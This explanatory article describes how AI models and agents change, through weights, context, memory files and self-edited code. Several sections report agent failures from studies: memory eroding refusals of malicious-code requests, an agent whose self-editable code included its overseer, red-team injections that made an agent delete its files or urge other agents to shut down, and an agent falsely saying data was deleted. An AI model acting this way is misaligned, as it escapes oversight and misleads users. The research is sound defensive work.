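# Do AI models change while they work, and what do saved weights let developers control?

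## What a model's weights are, and when they change

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, a small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. A model's weights are a very long list of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A useful model differs from a useless one of the same design only in its weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, describes the model as a network of connected units in which each connection has a weight that controls how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. Transformer gives an estimate of a trillion weights for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which would fill about two terabytes at two bytes per number, a common format.

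People who say that a chatbot "learns from its users" or "cannot change" often seem to be talking about its weights. Whether they are right depends on what the software does with the weights during training and while the chatbot is working.

### Running a model and training it

A language model's basic operation is the forward pass. The software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. These numbers go through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies them by its own weights, adds up the results and applies simple fixed functions. In most current language models, each layer also lets each position in the text use information from the positions before it. The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, which the software converts into a probability that it comes next. After "The capital of France is",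 a good model gives most of the probability to "Paris".

One forward pass yields probabilities for one next token. To write a paragraph, the software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the forward pass again on the longer text, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end. The pick usually involves some chance, which is why the same model can answer the same question differently at different times. The software keeps intermediate results for the text so far in a temporary cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each token. The cache changes during this process, which is called inference, but the weights don't, because the software only reads them.

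Training needs a target as well, and a rule for moving the weights towards it. The smallest possible model has one weight, *w*, and computes *w* times *x*. Suppose *w* = 2.0, the input *x* is 1 and the right answer is 3. The model outputs 2.0, and one training step then goes as follows:

- squared error = (*wx* − target)² = (2.0 − 3)² = 1
- gradient = 2(*wx* − target)*x* = 2 × (−1) × 1 = −2
- new *w* = 2.0 − 0.1 × (−2) = 2.2

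The gradient is the rate at which the error changes as *w* rises. Here it is negative, so raising *w* lowers the error, and the step size of 0.1 sets how far *w* moves. Raising *w* to 2.2 reduces the squared error to 0.64. Each further step closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so after ten steps in total, *w* is about 2.89.

Inference with the original model stops much earlier. The software takes *x* = 1, computes 2.0 and returns it. Without a target, it has no error to measure and no gradient to follow, so *w* stays at 2.0 no matter how many such computations it runs.

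A language model goes through the same steps with far more weights. In the first and longest phase of training, the target is the token that actually comes next in the text. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, which is 1.39 for a probability of 0.25 and 0.69 for 0.5. The software works backwards through the layers to find a gradient for every weight, then adjusts each weight slightly. Later phases use other signals, such as human ratings of whole answers, but they also update the weights.

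When a user types "wrong, the answer is 3", the model processes the correction as more text in its next forward pass, not as a training target. Telling a model in a chat that it did a good job doesn't change its weights either, as Transformer notes. A company may save the conversation and train on it later, but that is a separate process that produces a new set of weights.

Weights are numbers, so a developer can copy them to a file, called a checkpoint. A checkpoint sometimes also holds the other data needed to resume training. For the one-weight model, a checkpoint saved before the training step contains 2.0, and one saved after it contains 2.2. Anyone who keeps both files can restore either version of the model.

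Developers can check whether two checkpoints are identical, even with a trillion numbers in each, by using a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. A common hash, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. If any bit of the file changes, the fingerprint changes. Two different files could in principle share a fingerprint, but no one has a practical way to find such a pair for SHA-256. So if the file a company runs today has the same hash as the file it tested last month, the saved weights are the same. The hash covers only that file, though, and much of what changes in a chatbot is outside it.

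### Four things that people call "evolving"

The most common change is that the context grows with each exchange. The context is everything the model has before it in the current session, including its own earlier output. A model can pick up a format or a rule from examples there, which researchers call in-context learning. Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in about two million tokens, which Transformer estimated at roughly 25 novels. A new conversation starts without the earlier context unless another part of the system has saved it.

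When a chatbot seems to have changed, the change is often outside its weights. The chatbot may have persistent memory, meaning notes or files stored outside the weights that the system can read again in later sessions. Brodsky's *When AI remembers everything* describes OpenAI's memory feature for ChatGPT as the first in a widely used assistant to recall information persistently across interactions. According to Transformer, Anthropic's Claude also stores information from chats in a separate database and consults it when needed. The company that runs the chatbot can also change the harness, which is the software around the model, including its instructions, its tools and the code that calls it. Either change can look like learning to a user. For example, the chatbot may know a name on Thursday that it did not know on Wednesday, even though its weights are the same.

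A model's weights change when someone trains it further, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also leave the original weights unchanged. Low-rank adaptation, a popular method, does this by adding a small set of new trainable weights, called an adapter. Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers adjust Gemini models in this way. Some companies have begun to automate retraining. Inc. Russia reports that customers of Trajectory, an 18-person start-up, connect an open-weight model to their work applications, collect data on how well it performs and let the platform retrain it. Some systems also update their weights on the task they are solving (test-time training), but no major chatbot is known to do this routinely.

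Finally, the company may swap in a different model under the same product name. New models come out often. Zvi mentioned OpenAI's release of two, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, almost in passing in the weekly newsletter *AI #196* in November 2026. When a company moves its users to a successor, the old model's file stays the same and the service loads a different one.

| What changes | Does it carry over to a new conversation? | What happens to the weights file? |
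|---|---|---|
| Context | No | Same file, same hash |
| Persistent memory or harness | Yes | Same file, same hash |
| Weights | Usually | New values, new hash |
| Model in service | Yes | The service loads a different file |

An ordinary chatbot in 2026 normally has fixed weights, a context that grows during each conversation, and often some persistent memory, and its model is occasionally replaced. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that AI models learn "essentially *nothing*" once deployed, and that if a model fits its surroundings badly, human experts have to rebuild it with new data. It is therefore fair to say that the weights cannot change during ordinary use, but wrong to say this of the whole chatbot, because its context and any persistent memory can change.

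### Why developers keep the weights fixed

Updating a model after every conversation is technically possible. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which Columbia Engineering describes as models overwriting what they learned earlier when someone updates them with new information. For example, a model that computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ might learn task A, where the input (1, 1) should give 2, by setting both weights to 1. If it is then trained only on task B, where the input (1, 0) should give 3, training raises *w*₁ to 3. The second input is zero, so *w*₂ doesn't affect the error and stays at 1. The model now gets task B right, but it gives 4 for task A instead of 2.

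Annoyingly, the model could have learned both tasks. The values *w*₁ = 3 and *w*₂ = −1 solve both, and training on the two examples together would find them. Training on the new example alone doesn't favor those values over others that fit it.

Researchers first saw the effect in tiny models more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports some evidence that it may be worse in larger language models. An IBM article describes three kinds of remedy. Replay shows the model earlier data again, as in training on both examples at once. Regularization limits how far the important weights can move, and dynamic architectures add capacity for new skills. All three reduce forgetting, but none has eliminated it in models as large as the ones companies sell.

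Replay also costs money, because developers must store the old data and pay to process it again. They can reduce the expense by continuing from the existing weights and mixing in only some of the older data. Transformer describes this workaround, but the same article overstates the problem by saying that developers must retrain a model on everything it already learned plus the new material. Even the workaround can be too expensive. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied models that use sensor data to guide maintenance at Bosch, the German engineering company, as 25 product configurations came into production over five years. Each update had to preserve performance on the older configurations, but there is often too much data to store it all and retrain repeatedly. Continual-learning methods, which aim to add new knowledge while keeping the old, brought cost-related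 indicators more than 40 per cent below those of the alternatives, including plain fine-tuning. This is good evidence that forgetting is manageable where engineers can list what the model must not forget, but no such list exists for a general chatbot.

Static weights also make a model more predictable. "If it worked yesterday, it should work today," said Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM. A model that learned continuously might behave differently for different users. If every piece of feedback updated the model, according to an article in Transformer, malicious users could easily train it to be racist, and well-meaning users could erode its original training. In the same article, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned that safety tests done before release might no longer be valid for a model that kept learning afterward. For anyone concerned with control, this seems the most important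 reason to keep weights fixed, since a test result applies to the particular weights tested.

### Whether fixed weights are a serious limitation

Researchers disagree about how much is lost by this arrangement. Dupoux and colleagues think the loss is large. They argue that the world keeps changing and producing rare cases, so a larger training set cannot by itself prepare a model for what it will meet. They propose a system that chooses its own data and switches between learning by observation and learning by action. Nobody has built such a system, and they accept that a more adaptable one would be harder to control.

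The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made a more everyday version of this complaint. His human video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's, and he has no comparable way to help a model get better at the job. When he raised this with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in February 2026, Amodei said that broad training plus in-context learning may be enough without learning on the job. He gave the example of a coding model, which reads a whole codebase into its context, where a new employee would need months to learn it. He also said there was "a good chance" of solving continual learning within a year or two. His colleague Sholto Douglas had predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, according to Transformer.

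Patel replied to the coding example that a codebase is already a written memory of the work, which few other jobs have. Much of the dispute depends on whether an experienced worker's knowledge can be written down and given to a model. If it can, fixed weights are a minor limitation, but longer contexts and better notes will not supply any large part of it that can't be written down.

Most of the forecasters have a stake, so their forecasts deserve some caution. Amodei and Douglas work for a company that sells models with fixed weights. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, was less enthusiastic about Nested Learning, a much-praised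 Google method from 2025. He told Transformer that it was probably just making the model "forget a little bit less". The forecasts also cover different things. Dupoux and colleagues say "probably decades" about fully autonomous learners of broad scope, and a commercial model that improved at one customer's work could arrive long before that.

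## How a model adapts within a session while its weights stay fixed

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) drew wide attention to in-context learning with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. The researchers gave the model tasks purely as text and did not update its weights. They typically put 10 to 100 worked examples in the context, as many as would fit in its 2,048 tokens, followed by a new case for the model to complete. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3 per cent with only an instruction, 68.0 per cent with one example and 71.2 per cent with many. Larger models often gained more from the examples.

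It is debatable how much of this is learning. Knowing the answer to one trivia question doesn't help with the next, so the TriviaQA examples probably helped by showing what kind of answer was wanted. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a task afresh or recognizes one from its training. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, review later evidence on both sides. In one experiment, researchers replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones, and performance fell surprisingly little, which suggests recognition. But a later study found that larger models begin to follow deliberately switched labels. The preprint *Computation or Weight Adaptation?* also reports that language models can find the regularities in arbitrary word sequences unlike their training text. Recognition seems to explain many of the gains, but it's hard to see how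 it could explain the last two results.

### Attention and the key-value cache

A model draws on earlier text through an operation called attention. In every layer, the software multiplies each token's list of numbers by three sets of weights to produce three new lists, called the query, the key and the value. For the newest token, it then does the following:

1. It compares the token's query with the key of every token so far, including its own, by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. This gives each token a match score.
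2. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total.
3. It multiplies each token's value by its share and adds up the results.

Suppose three tokens have match scores of 2, 0 and 0. The first gets a share of 7.39 / (7.39 + 1 + 1), or about 79 per cent, and the other two split the rest. The newest token's processing then depends mostly on the first token's value. With different text, the same weights would give different shares.

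If a user writes "a zorb is a kind of boat" and later asks where to keep a zorb, attention can carry information from "boat" to the later question. One known mechanism of this type is the induction head, which forms during training and lets a model match a pattern from earlier in the text and copy what came next. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) lists induction heads as one of several explanations of in-context learning.

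During inference, the software stores the keys and values in a temporary cache, which engineers call the key-value cache. It doesn't need to store old queries, because each token uses its query only once. In ordinary chat models, a token can't use information from later tokens, so its key and value don't change once computed.

The cache can be large. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and each layer stores a key and a value for every token, each containing 12,288 numbers. At two bytes per number, that is about 4.7 megabytes per token and nearly 10 gigabytes for a full context. Many newer models shrink the cache by sharing keys and values within a layer.

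After a session ends, the software eventually deletes the cache to free memory for other users. Little is lost, because the software can rebuild the cache from the text and the weights. When someone reopens an old chat, the service feeds the saved transcript back to the model, which again responds in light of the earlier exchange. If the transcript is also gone, everything the model picked up from it is lost, except any notes the system stored elsewhere.

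A model can lose access to some information before the session ends. When the text becomes too long for the model, many coding tools replace the older part with a summary, a process called compaction. The model can no longer use any detail that the summary leaves out.

### Context as a temporary change to the weights

In-context learning looks so much like training that some researchers describe it as a hidden form of fine-tuning. Dherin and colleagues make this idea mathematically exact in a theorem about a transformer block, which is one layer of a typical language model. The block contains an attention step followed by a small network, which first multiplies the attention output by a matrix of weights, *W*.

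Let *a* be the attention output for a token without the context, and let *d* be the difference that the context makes, so that the output with the context is *a* + *d*. The theorem says that the block would produce the same result without the context if its weights changed by

Δ*W* = (*W d*) *a*ᵀ / |*a*|²

Here *a*ᵀ is *a* written as a row, and |*a*|² is the sum of its squared entries. For example, let *W* be the identity matrix, which leaves any input as it is, and let *a* = (1, 0) and *d* = (0, 1):

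- *W d* = (0, 1) and |*a*|² = 1, so Δ*W* has rows (0, 0) and (1, 0)
- the altered matrix *W* + Δ*W* has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1)
- altered weights applied to *a*: (1×1 + 0×0, 1×1 + 1×0) = (1, 1)
- original weights applied to *a* + *d*: (1, 1)

The two results agree for any *W*, *a* and *d* as long as *a* isn't zero. Multiplying Δ*W* by *a* gives *W d* times *a*ᵀ*a* / |*a*|², and that fraction is always 1. The altered weights therefore produce *W a* + *W d*, which is *W*(*a* + *d*).

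The change has rank one, meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row. It is the smallest change to *W* that has this effect, measured by the sum of its squared entries. It doesn't change the output for inputs at right angles to *a*, so in the example the altered matrix still turns (0, 1) into (0, 1).

In real models, most blocks also carry the attention output around the small network and add it back at the end, so Dherin and colleagues add a second correction to the formula, for a list of constants called a bias. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends a simpler version of the result to every token position and to a more realistic block. Goldwaser and colleagues adapted the result to designs without these biases, such as Gemma and Llama. They tested their method on Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google,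 by asking for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. They then removed the request and computed altered weights for each new token. With 32-bit numbers, the altered model chose the same token as the original every time. With 16-bit numbers, the basic method matched 87.5 per cent of tokens and a more stable version matched all of them.

None of this changes the stored weights. Dherin and colleagues call the update "implicit" because the hardware never computes it when the model runs normally. They did compute it in their experiments, but they first had to run the model with the context to find *d*.

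The update also differs from ordinary training because it depends on the token, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights that applies to every token. Suppose a second token has the same *a* = (1, 0), but the context affects it twice as much, so *d* = (0, 2). The altered weights would have to turn (1, 0) into (1, 1) for the first token and (1, 2) for the second, which no single matrix can do. Dherin and colleagues fitted a single matrix that approximates the effect of a context on many inputs, but only in a one-layer model trained to fit straight-line relationships.

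The formula also doesn't show that a model is learning. It holds for any weights, including the random ones a model has before training, when it can't learn anything useful from its context. Dherin and colleagues also write the updates as steps of gradient descent, the method used in training, but they acknowledge that any series of additions to the weights can be written that way. Their experiments are better evidence, because in small models trained on the same straight-line tasks, the implicit updates and real fine-tuning reduced the error in similar ways and changed the weights in similar directions. The comparison with training is therefore reasonable for those models, but it's unknown whether it holds for a commercial chatbot. Goldwaser and colleagues caution that their equivalence doesn't mean a model actually runs this learning procedure.

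### Drift over a long session

Context also builds up when nobody is trying to teach the model anything. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as a change in a model's stated answer or chosen action after context has accumulated. That context may be an attempt at persuasion or just material the model read during a task.

In *ContextEcho* (2026), the most detailed recent measurement, Ding, Yu and colleagues collected 57 long sessions, mostly from people using coding agents, which are systems that let a model edit files and run commands. They copied the context at several points, added an unrelated question to the copy, such as "What's your favorite programming language?", and discarded the copy after the model answered so that the question could not affect the session. For comparison, they asked the same model the same question after meaningless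 filler text of equal length. Another model, which could not see the context, scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like an assistant).

Of 23 models tested on one real coding session of 9,643 agent steps, 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower after the session than after the filler. In one case, the model answered that it had no preference after the filler but chose Python after the coding session. The weights were the same both times, so they can't explain the difference.

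The drift often appeared by the first point measured and did not grow steadily. Compaction did not reliably remove it, but one short exchange restating the expected behavior removed it in nearly all the models measured. Unrelated sessions caused about as much drift, so these models were probably reacting to coding work in general rather than to this session's history. Judges agreed only moderately in a second check of the scoring, but simple counts of features such as hedging phrases showed the same overall shift.

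A stated preference for Python is harmless, and the real context helped models continue the same task. But in plain chat, some models wrote longer answers and got worse at following an instruction to output only a single command, which could break software that expects a fixed format.

A common explanation for drift is that the original instructions get a smaller share of attention as the text grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites this hypothesis from earlier work that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. If an instruction gets 20 times as much attention as each other token, its share is about 17 per cent among 100 other tokens but 0.2 per cent among 10,000. A shrinking share can't fully explain what Ding and colleagues found, because their filler text was as long as the real context. Drift also may not keep growing. *Drift No More?* (2025) presents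 a model in which it settles at a stable level.

Drift can also affect an agent's goals. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of agents working with contexts of more than 100,000 tokens, found that every agent it tested had some tendency to abandon its assigned goal, particularly under pressure from competing goals. More recent agents did better in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026). Told to maximize profits in a simulated stock market, they mostly kept to that goal even under pressure. But when the researchers gave them the context of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too and did not return to the goal. The drift passed from one model to another through text, without any transfer of weights, so a developer who replaces a misbehaving model but keeps its transcript may keep the problem.

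*The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of three open-weight models during conversations and found that they drifted most in philosophical discussions and therapy-style chats, but generally stayed stable in coding conversations. Both this finding and that of Ding and colleagues could be right, because Ding and colleagues asked personal questions after long sessions with tools. A model might remain a steady assistant while it codes and still answer an unrelated question differently afterward. Either way, a safety test in a fresh chat covers only part of what the same weights will do, so developers should repeat it with long, realistic contexts.

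### Why identical weights can give different answers

A different answer to the same question doesn't prove that the model has changed. The usual reason is that tokens are sampled at random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. At temperature 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score, which should in principle make the answers identical.

In practice, a model with fixed weights often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's September 2025 article *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which the open-weight model Qwen3-235B received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as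 "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The cause was rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down to 1,000 after each addition. But 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the batch size can change how the software divides up its sums. When two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks. That token then becomes part of the context, so the rest of the answer may differ too.

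An answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is, even though no information passes between users. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics chips can also change responses. The problem was worse in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, because an early difference can change the steps that follow.

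Developers can fix the order of addition. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, fixing the order slowed a job from 26 seconds to 42, even with the faster of two versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option for SGLang, a program for running language models.

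### Checking whether the weights changed

Someone who runs the model can find out whether its weights changed during a task:

1. Before the task, hash every file of weights, including any adapters. Ask the model a test question many times in fresh sessions and record the answers.
2. Run the task, ask the question again at the end of the session, and hash the files a second time.
3. Start fresh sessions with persistent memory switched off and the same instructions and settings as in step 1, and repeat the question.

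If the hashes match and the answers return to those in step 1, the context probably caused the change. If the hashes match but the new answers persist, the likely cause is stored notes, a change to the harness or a different model being served. If the hashes differ, the weights file has changed, though someone may only have saved the same weights in another format.

A matching hash shows that the weights file is unchanged, but the model runs on a copy loaded into the machine's memory. A system that updates its weights during a task could change that copy without touching the file. Engineers who suspect this can check by hashing the loaded weights as well.

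The test question needs many repetitions because single answers vary. If a model answers "yes" 70 per cent of the time and "no" otherwise, two answers will disagree 42 per cent of the time even when nothing has changed. But if it answers "yes" 35 times out of 50 in fresh sessions and only 20 times out of 50 at the end of a long one, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. At temperature 0 with a fixed order of addition, one exact comparison is enough for that question.

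Customers of a hosted chatbot can repeat a question in a new session, but they can't hash the weights themselves. They have to rely on the company or an outside auditor with access to its servers to do that.

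## How an agent changes through stored notes, instructions and code

An agent with fixed weights can still behave differently next week if it saves something that later sessions use, such as a note about a customer, a new set of instructions or new code for the harness.

### From a stored note to a changed action

OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to chat apps, files and tools, has a typical memory system. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran agents on it in February 2026 and described them in *Agents of Chaos*. Text files held each agent's persona, operating instructions, tool conventions and user profile, and the software added these to the model's context on every turn. Other files held long-term memory and daily logs, which the agent could search. Before compaction, the software prompted the agent to save anything important. The agent could edit all of these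 files, including its operating instructions.

A customer-service agent with a memory like this might go through the following cycle:

1. A customer asks for a refund that the shop's policy doesn't allow. The agent grants it and gets a high rating.
2. The harness saves a note: "Issued refund, rating 95."
3. A week later, another customer asks about the exchange policy. The harness searches the notes for similar cases and adds this one to the context.
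4. The model reads the note and issues a refund that nobody requested.

An agent's behavior can change even though its weights are the same in the last step as in the first. For *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service with the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B, giving the agent ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its answers stayed about equally safe until round 60, when they suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it.

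An agent can change more abruptly by editing its own instructions than by storing notes. If it adds the line "Offer a refund before the customer asks" to its instruction file, that line can affect every later task, because the harness loads the file on every turn. A note affects a task only when the search retrieves it.

A change to the source code can take effect without the model reading it. If an agent removes the step in its harness that requires a person to confirm each payment, payments will go out unconfirmed after the next restart, regardless of what is in the model's context.

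### Memory and refusals in the misevolution study

Shao and colleagues call it "misevolution" when an agent's changes to itself have unintended, harmful results. Their best-known figure comes from SE-Agent, a coding agent that keeps a memory of strategies drawn from its past attempts. They ran it with the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B for three rounds on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software. The memory raised the share of problems solved from 46 to 60 per cent.

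The researchers then gave the agent 160 requests for malicious code, with and without the memory. Another model, GPT-4o, scored the responses and counted one as a refusal only if the agent clearly declined and wrote no code.

| Setup | Refused | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| With memory | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| With memory and a warning about it | 66.9% | 13.1% |

The agent refused 159 requests without memory and 87 with it, although the memory came from fixing ordinary bugs. In a quarter of the cases with memory, the agent neither refused nor produced code that counted as a successful attack.

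However, the comparison changed the instructions as well as the memory. Without memory, the instructions said only that the model was a helpful coding assistant, but with memory they also encouraged it to use strategies from "previous successful software engineering tasks" to complete the current one. That addition alone might make a model more likely to comply with a request for malware placed below it. The study therefore shows the combined effect of the notes and the added instruction on this agent, but not how much of the fall came from the notes themselves.

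In the last row, the agent was warned that its memories were "for reference only" and that it must decide independently. The warning recovered 12.5 of the 45 percentage points and didn't reduce the number of bugs the agent fixed. Shao and colleagues conclude that this kind of prompt reduces the problem without fixing its cause, and they call for better retrieval and for models trained to resist bad lessons in their memory.

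Another test used handwritten memories. Each of 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance came with three past successes and three failures that together favored the wrong action for the new request. Without the memories, the seven models gave no unsafe responses. With them, an average of 71.8 per cent of responses were unsafe, and adding a warning reduced this to 51.4 per cent. Results varied widely by model, and in one run the judge counted 14 of GPT-5's 40 responses as unsafe, compared with 39 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Gemini offered a user with a gunshot wound only reassurance and a suggestion to breathe deeply.

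These memories were deliberately misleading, and in the customer-service cases the instructions also defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. The test is good evidence that capable models will follow misleading memories, but it doesn't measure how often real agents accumulate them.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, let an agent edit its entire codebase. In each round, the software tests the current version on a set of benchmarks and saves the results in an archive. The best version so far then looks through the archive, chooses an improvement and writes the next version. For each problem, "best" means the highest value of

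*U* = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds)

The formula has no term for safety. The software keeps the cost and time terms from going below zero, and it halves the total if the agent runs out of time. Solving a problem for $2 in 150 seconds earns 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.125 = 0.825. An agent that gave up immediately and spent nothing would earn 0.5, about as much as one that solved the problem but used all the money and time allowed.

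The agent's score on 50 SWE-bench Verified problems rose from 17 to 53 per cent over 15 rounds, with no change to any weights. The rounds cost about $7,000 in total, and most of the system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At first, the agent could edit a file only by overwriting all of it, but it soon wrote itself tools for changing selected lines. It later added a tool for finding where a program defines a name.

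The gain was large but uneven, with the last three versions scoring 27, 53 and 51 per cent. The loop also used the same 50 problems to choose between versions, so the improvement on new problems might be smaller. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that their five-minute limit may have lowered the starting score, and that much of the early gain came from faster and cheaper editing. On difficult mathematics and science questions, where the underlying reasoning model already did well by itself, the agent improved little.

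The system also included an overseer, a model that checked on the agent every 30 seconds and could stop it. But the agent was free to edit the overseer's code, which seems a serious weakness in a safety measure. Robeyns and colleagues suggest adding safety tests to the benchmarks for each version, though their own benchmarks measured only capabilities.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, applied the idea to OpenClaw, a much larger program with live users. MOSS tests a changed version before adopting it:

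1. It collects conversations in which the agent did badly, using a background scan and complaints from users.
2. An outside coding agent, such as Claude Code, finds the cause, plans a repair and edits the harness. Separate review steps can reject the plan or the code.
3. MOSS builds the new version and runs it several times on the failed tasks in containers, which are isolated software environments.
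4. A model grades each task on four to seven points, chosen before any code changed, and another step compares the grades with the old ones.
5. If the new version is good enough, MOSS asks the user for permission and swaps it in.
6. For up to 90 seconds, it checks that the new version is running properly. Three passes in a row confirm the swap. Otherwise, MOSS returns to the last version known to work.

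In a trial with the model DeepSeek V3.2, one MOSS cycle raised the mean score on four office tasks from 0.25 to 0.61. Only one task had a mean score above the pass mark of 0.75. This task, tracing failed restocking jobs in English, rose to 0.90, while the Chinese version reached 0.46. MOSS approved the swap automatically in this trial. The final score came from the same four tasks that MOSS had based its repair on, so the result shows that the process can repair a known fault, but not that it leaves everything else intact.

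The final health check tests only whether the program is running and responding, so a version that runs smoothly but gives worse advice would pass. The test containers also leave out the user's stored memory, so the new code isn't run with the old notes until after the swap. Restoring the old code leaves the notes in place, so a full rollback has to cover memory too.

Cai and colleagues argue that it is better to make a repair in code than in a note, because code runs every time, while a model may overlook one note among hundreds. Their argument holds for one of their two changes, which blocks commands that bundle several lookups together. The other adds a hint to the results of certain tools, which works only if the model follows it.

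Neither project measured whether the changed agent still refused harmful requests, and it might not. In one of Shao and colleagues' experiments, software optimized the steps Qwen2.5-72B used to solve coding problems. In the resulting procedure, the model wrote three answers and then chose one. After this seemingly harmless change, refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The selection step tended to pick the more detailed answer, which could be the more complete malware. Adding a safety reminder to that step raised refusals only to 13.1 per cent.

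Tools that an agent writes for itself can also cause trouble later. In another experiment, the agent first received a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive, and could save a tool for it. It then received a similar job with a trap, such as an archive built to overwrite system files. Across eight models, agents handled an average of 65.5 per cent of the trapped jobs unsafely. Sometimes the saved tool was flawed, and sometimes the tool was sound but the agent left out a necessary check.

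### Stores that other people can change

The agents in these experiments changed mostly in response to their own work. Shapira and colleagues studied what happens when other people interact with an agent. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to break six agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or the open-weight Kimi K2.5. The agents had email accounts, unrestricted use of the command line and permission to edit any file in their workspace. This setup went against OpenClaw's security advice, and the researchers looked for possible failures rather than measuring how common they were.

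One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for its chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file. The researcher could still edit the document online, and added "holidays" on which Ash should behave in certain ways, including one on which it should try to get other agents to shut down. Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher reworded the instructions until it complied. Ash also removed people from the server because they appeared in a table of banned members, and shared the link with other agents without being asked. The edits would not have changed the memory file's hash, because the link in the file stayed the same.

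In another attack, a researcher targeted Ash's identity checks by adopting its owner's display name. Ash noticed this in the channel where they had already been talking, but not in a new private channel, where it didn't have the earlier conversation. There, it followed the researcher's instructions to delete its memory, tool settings and persona files, and then accepted a new name and a new administrator. Better weights might have made Ash more suspicious, but a file listing its owner's permanent user ID would have too.

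An agent can also still have access to information after deleting it from its notes. When a researcher named Alex complained that Ash had violated his privacy, Ash removed names from its memory files and said the record was gone. But the conversation containing the names was still in its context, and in another chat Ash showed that it knew who Alex was.

### Whether changes are safer outside the weights

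*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) recommends keeping new information outside the weights at first, mainly because a person can correct or delete a memory item without retraining the model. Only stable patterns would go into the weights, and only after regression tests, which check that a system can still do what it did before. The paper has no experiments to support this design, but its argument fits what the other studies found. A person can read the lines MOSS added to the harness but can't read a lesson directly from a trillion changed weights. Robeyns and colleagues likewise expect greater risks from a system that updates its weights as well as its code.

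A test of the model alone misses these changes. A developer who tested Qwen3-Coder without memory would have reported a refusal rate of 99.4 per cent, but the agent refused barely half the time when it used its memory. Reading the stored material may not give enough warning either, since a reviewer could easily have approved a workflow that writes three answers and picks one.

Changes stored outside the weights are easier to undo, but only if someone has kept the earlier versions and retests the whole agent after each change. Abbas and colleagues also want rules about what an agent may write, a record of where each item came from, and expiry dates. Without such measures, being able to delete notes is of limited use because nobody knows which ones to delete.

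### Finding which store caused a change

A store, here, is any place where an agent can leave something that affects its later behavior. Someone who runs an agent can trace a change to a particular store as follows:

1. **List every store the agent can write to.** Include notes, logs, saved skills and tools, instruction files, source code, installed software and scheduled jobs. Add online documents that its files link to, and any channel it shares with other agents, such as the message board OpenAI's agents used during their July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Comparing the disk before and after a day's work will often turn up stores that nobody thought of.
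2. **Record versions of each one.** Save a dated copy and a hash whenever a store changes. For a linked document, save the text as well as the link.
3. **Confirm that the agent has changed.** Run the same tasks several times with the old stores and with the current ones, using the same model and settings and a fresh session each time. Work on a copy of the agent and reset it before every run, because the test tasks may themselves create new notes.
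4. **Clear one store at a time.** Start from the current agent, clear one store or return it to its earlier version, and rerun the tasks. Put the store back before trying the next. If the program can't run without a store, as with source code, use the earlier version.

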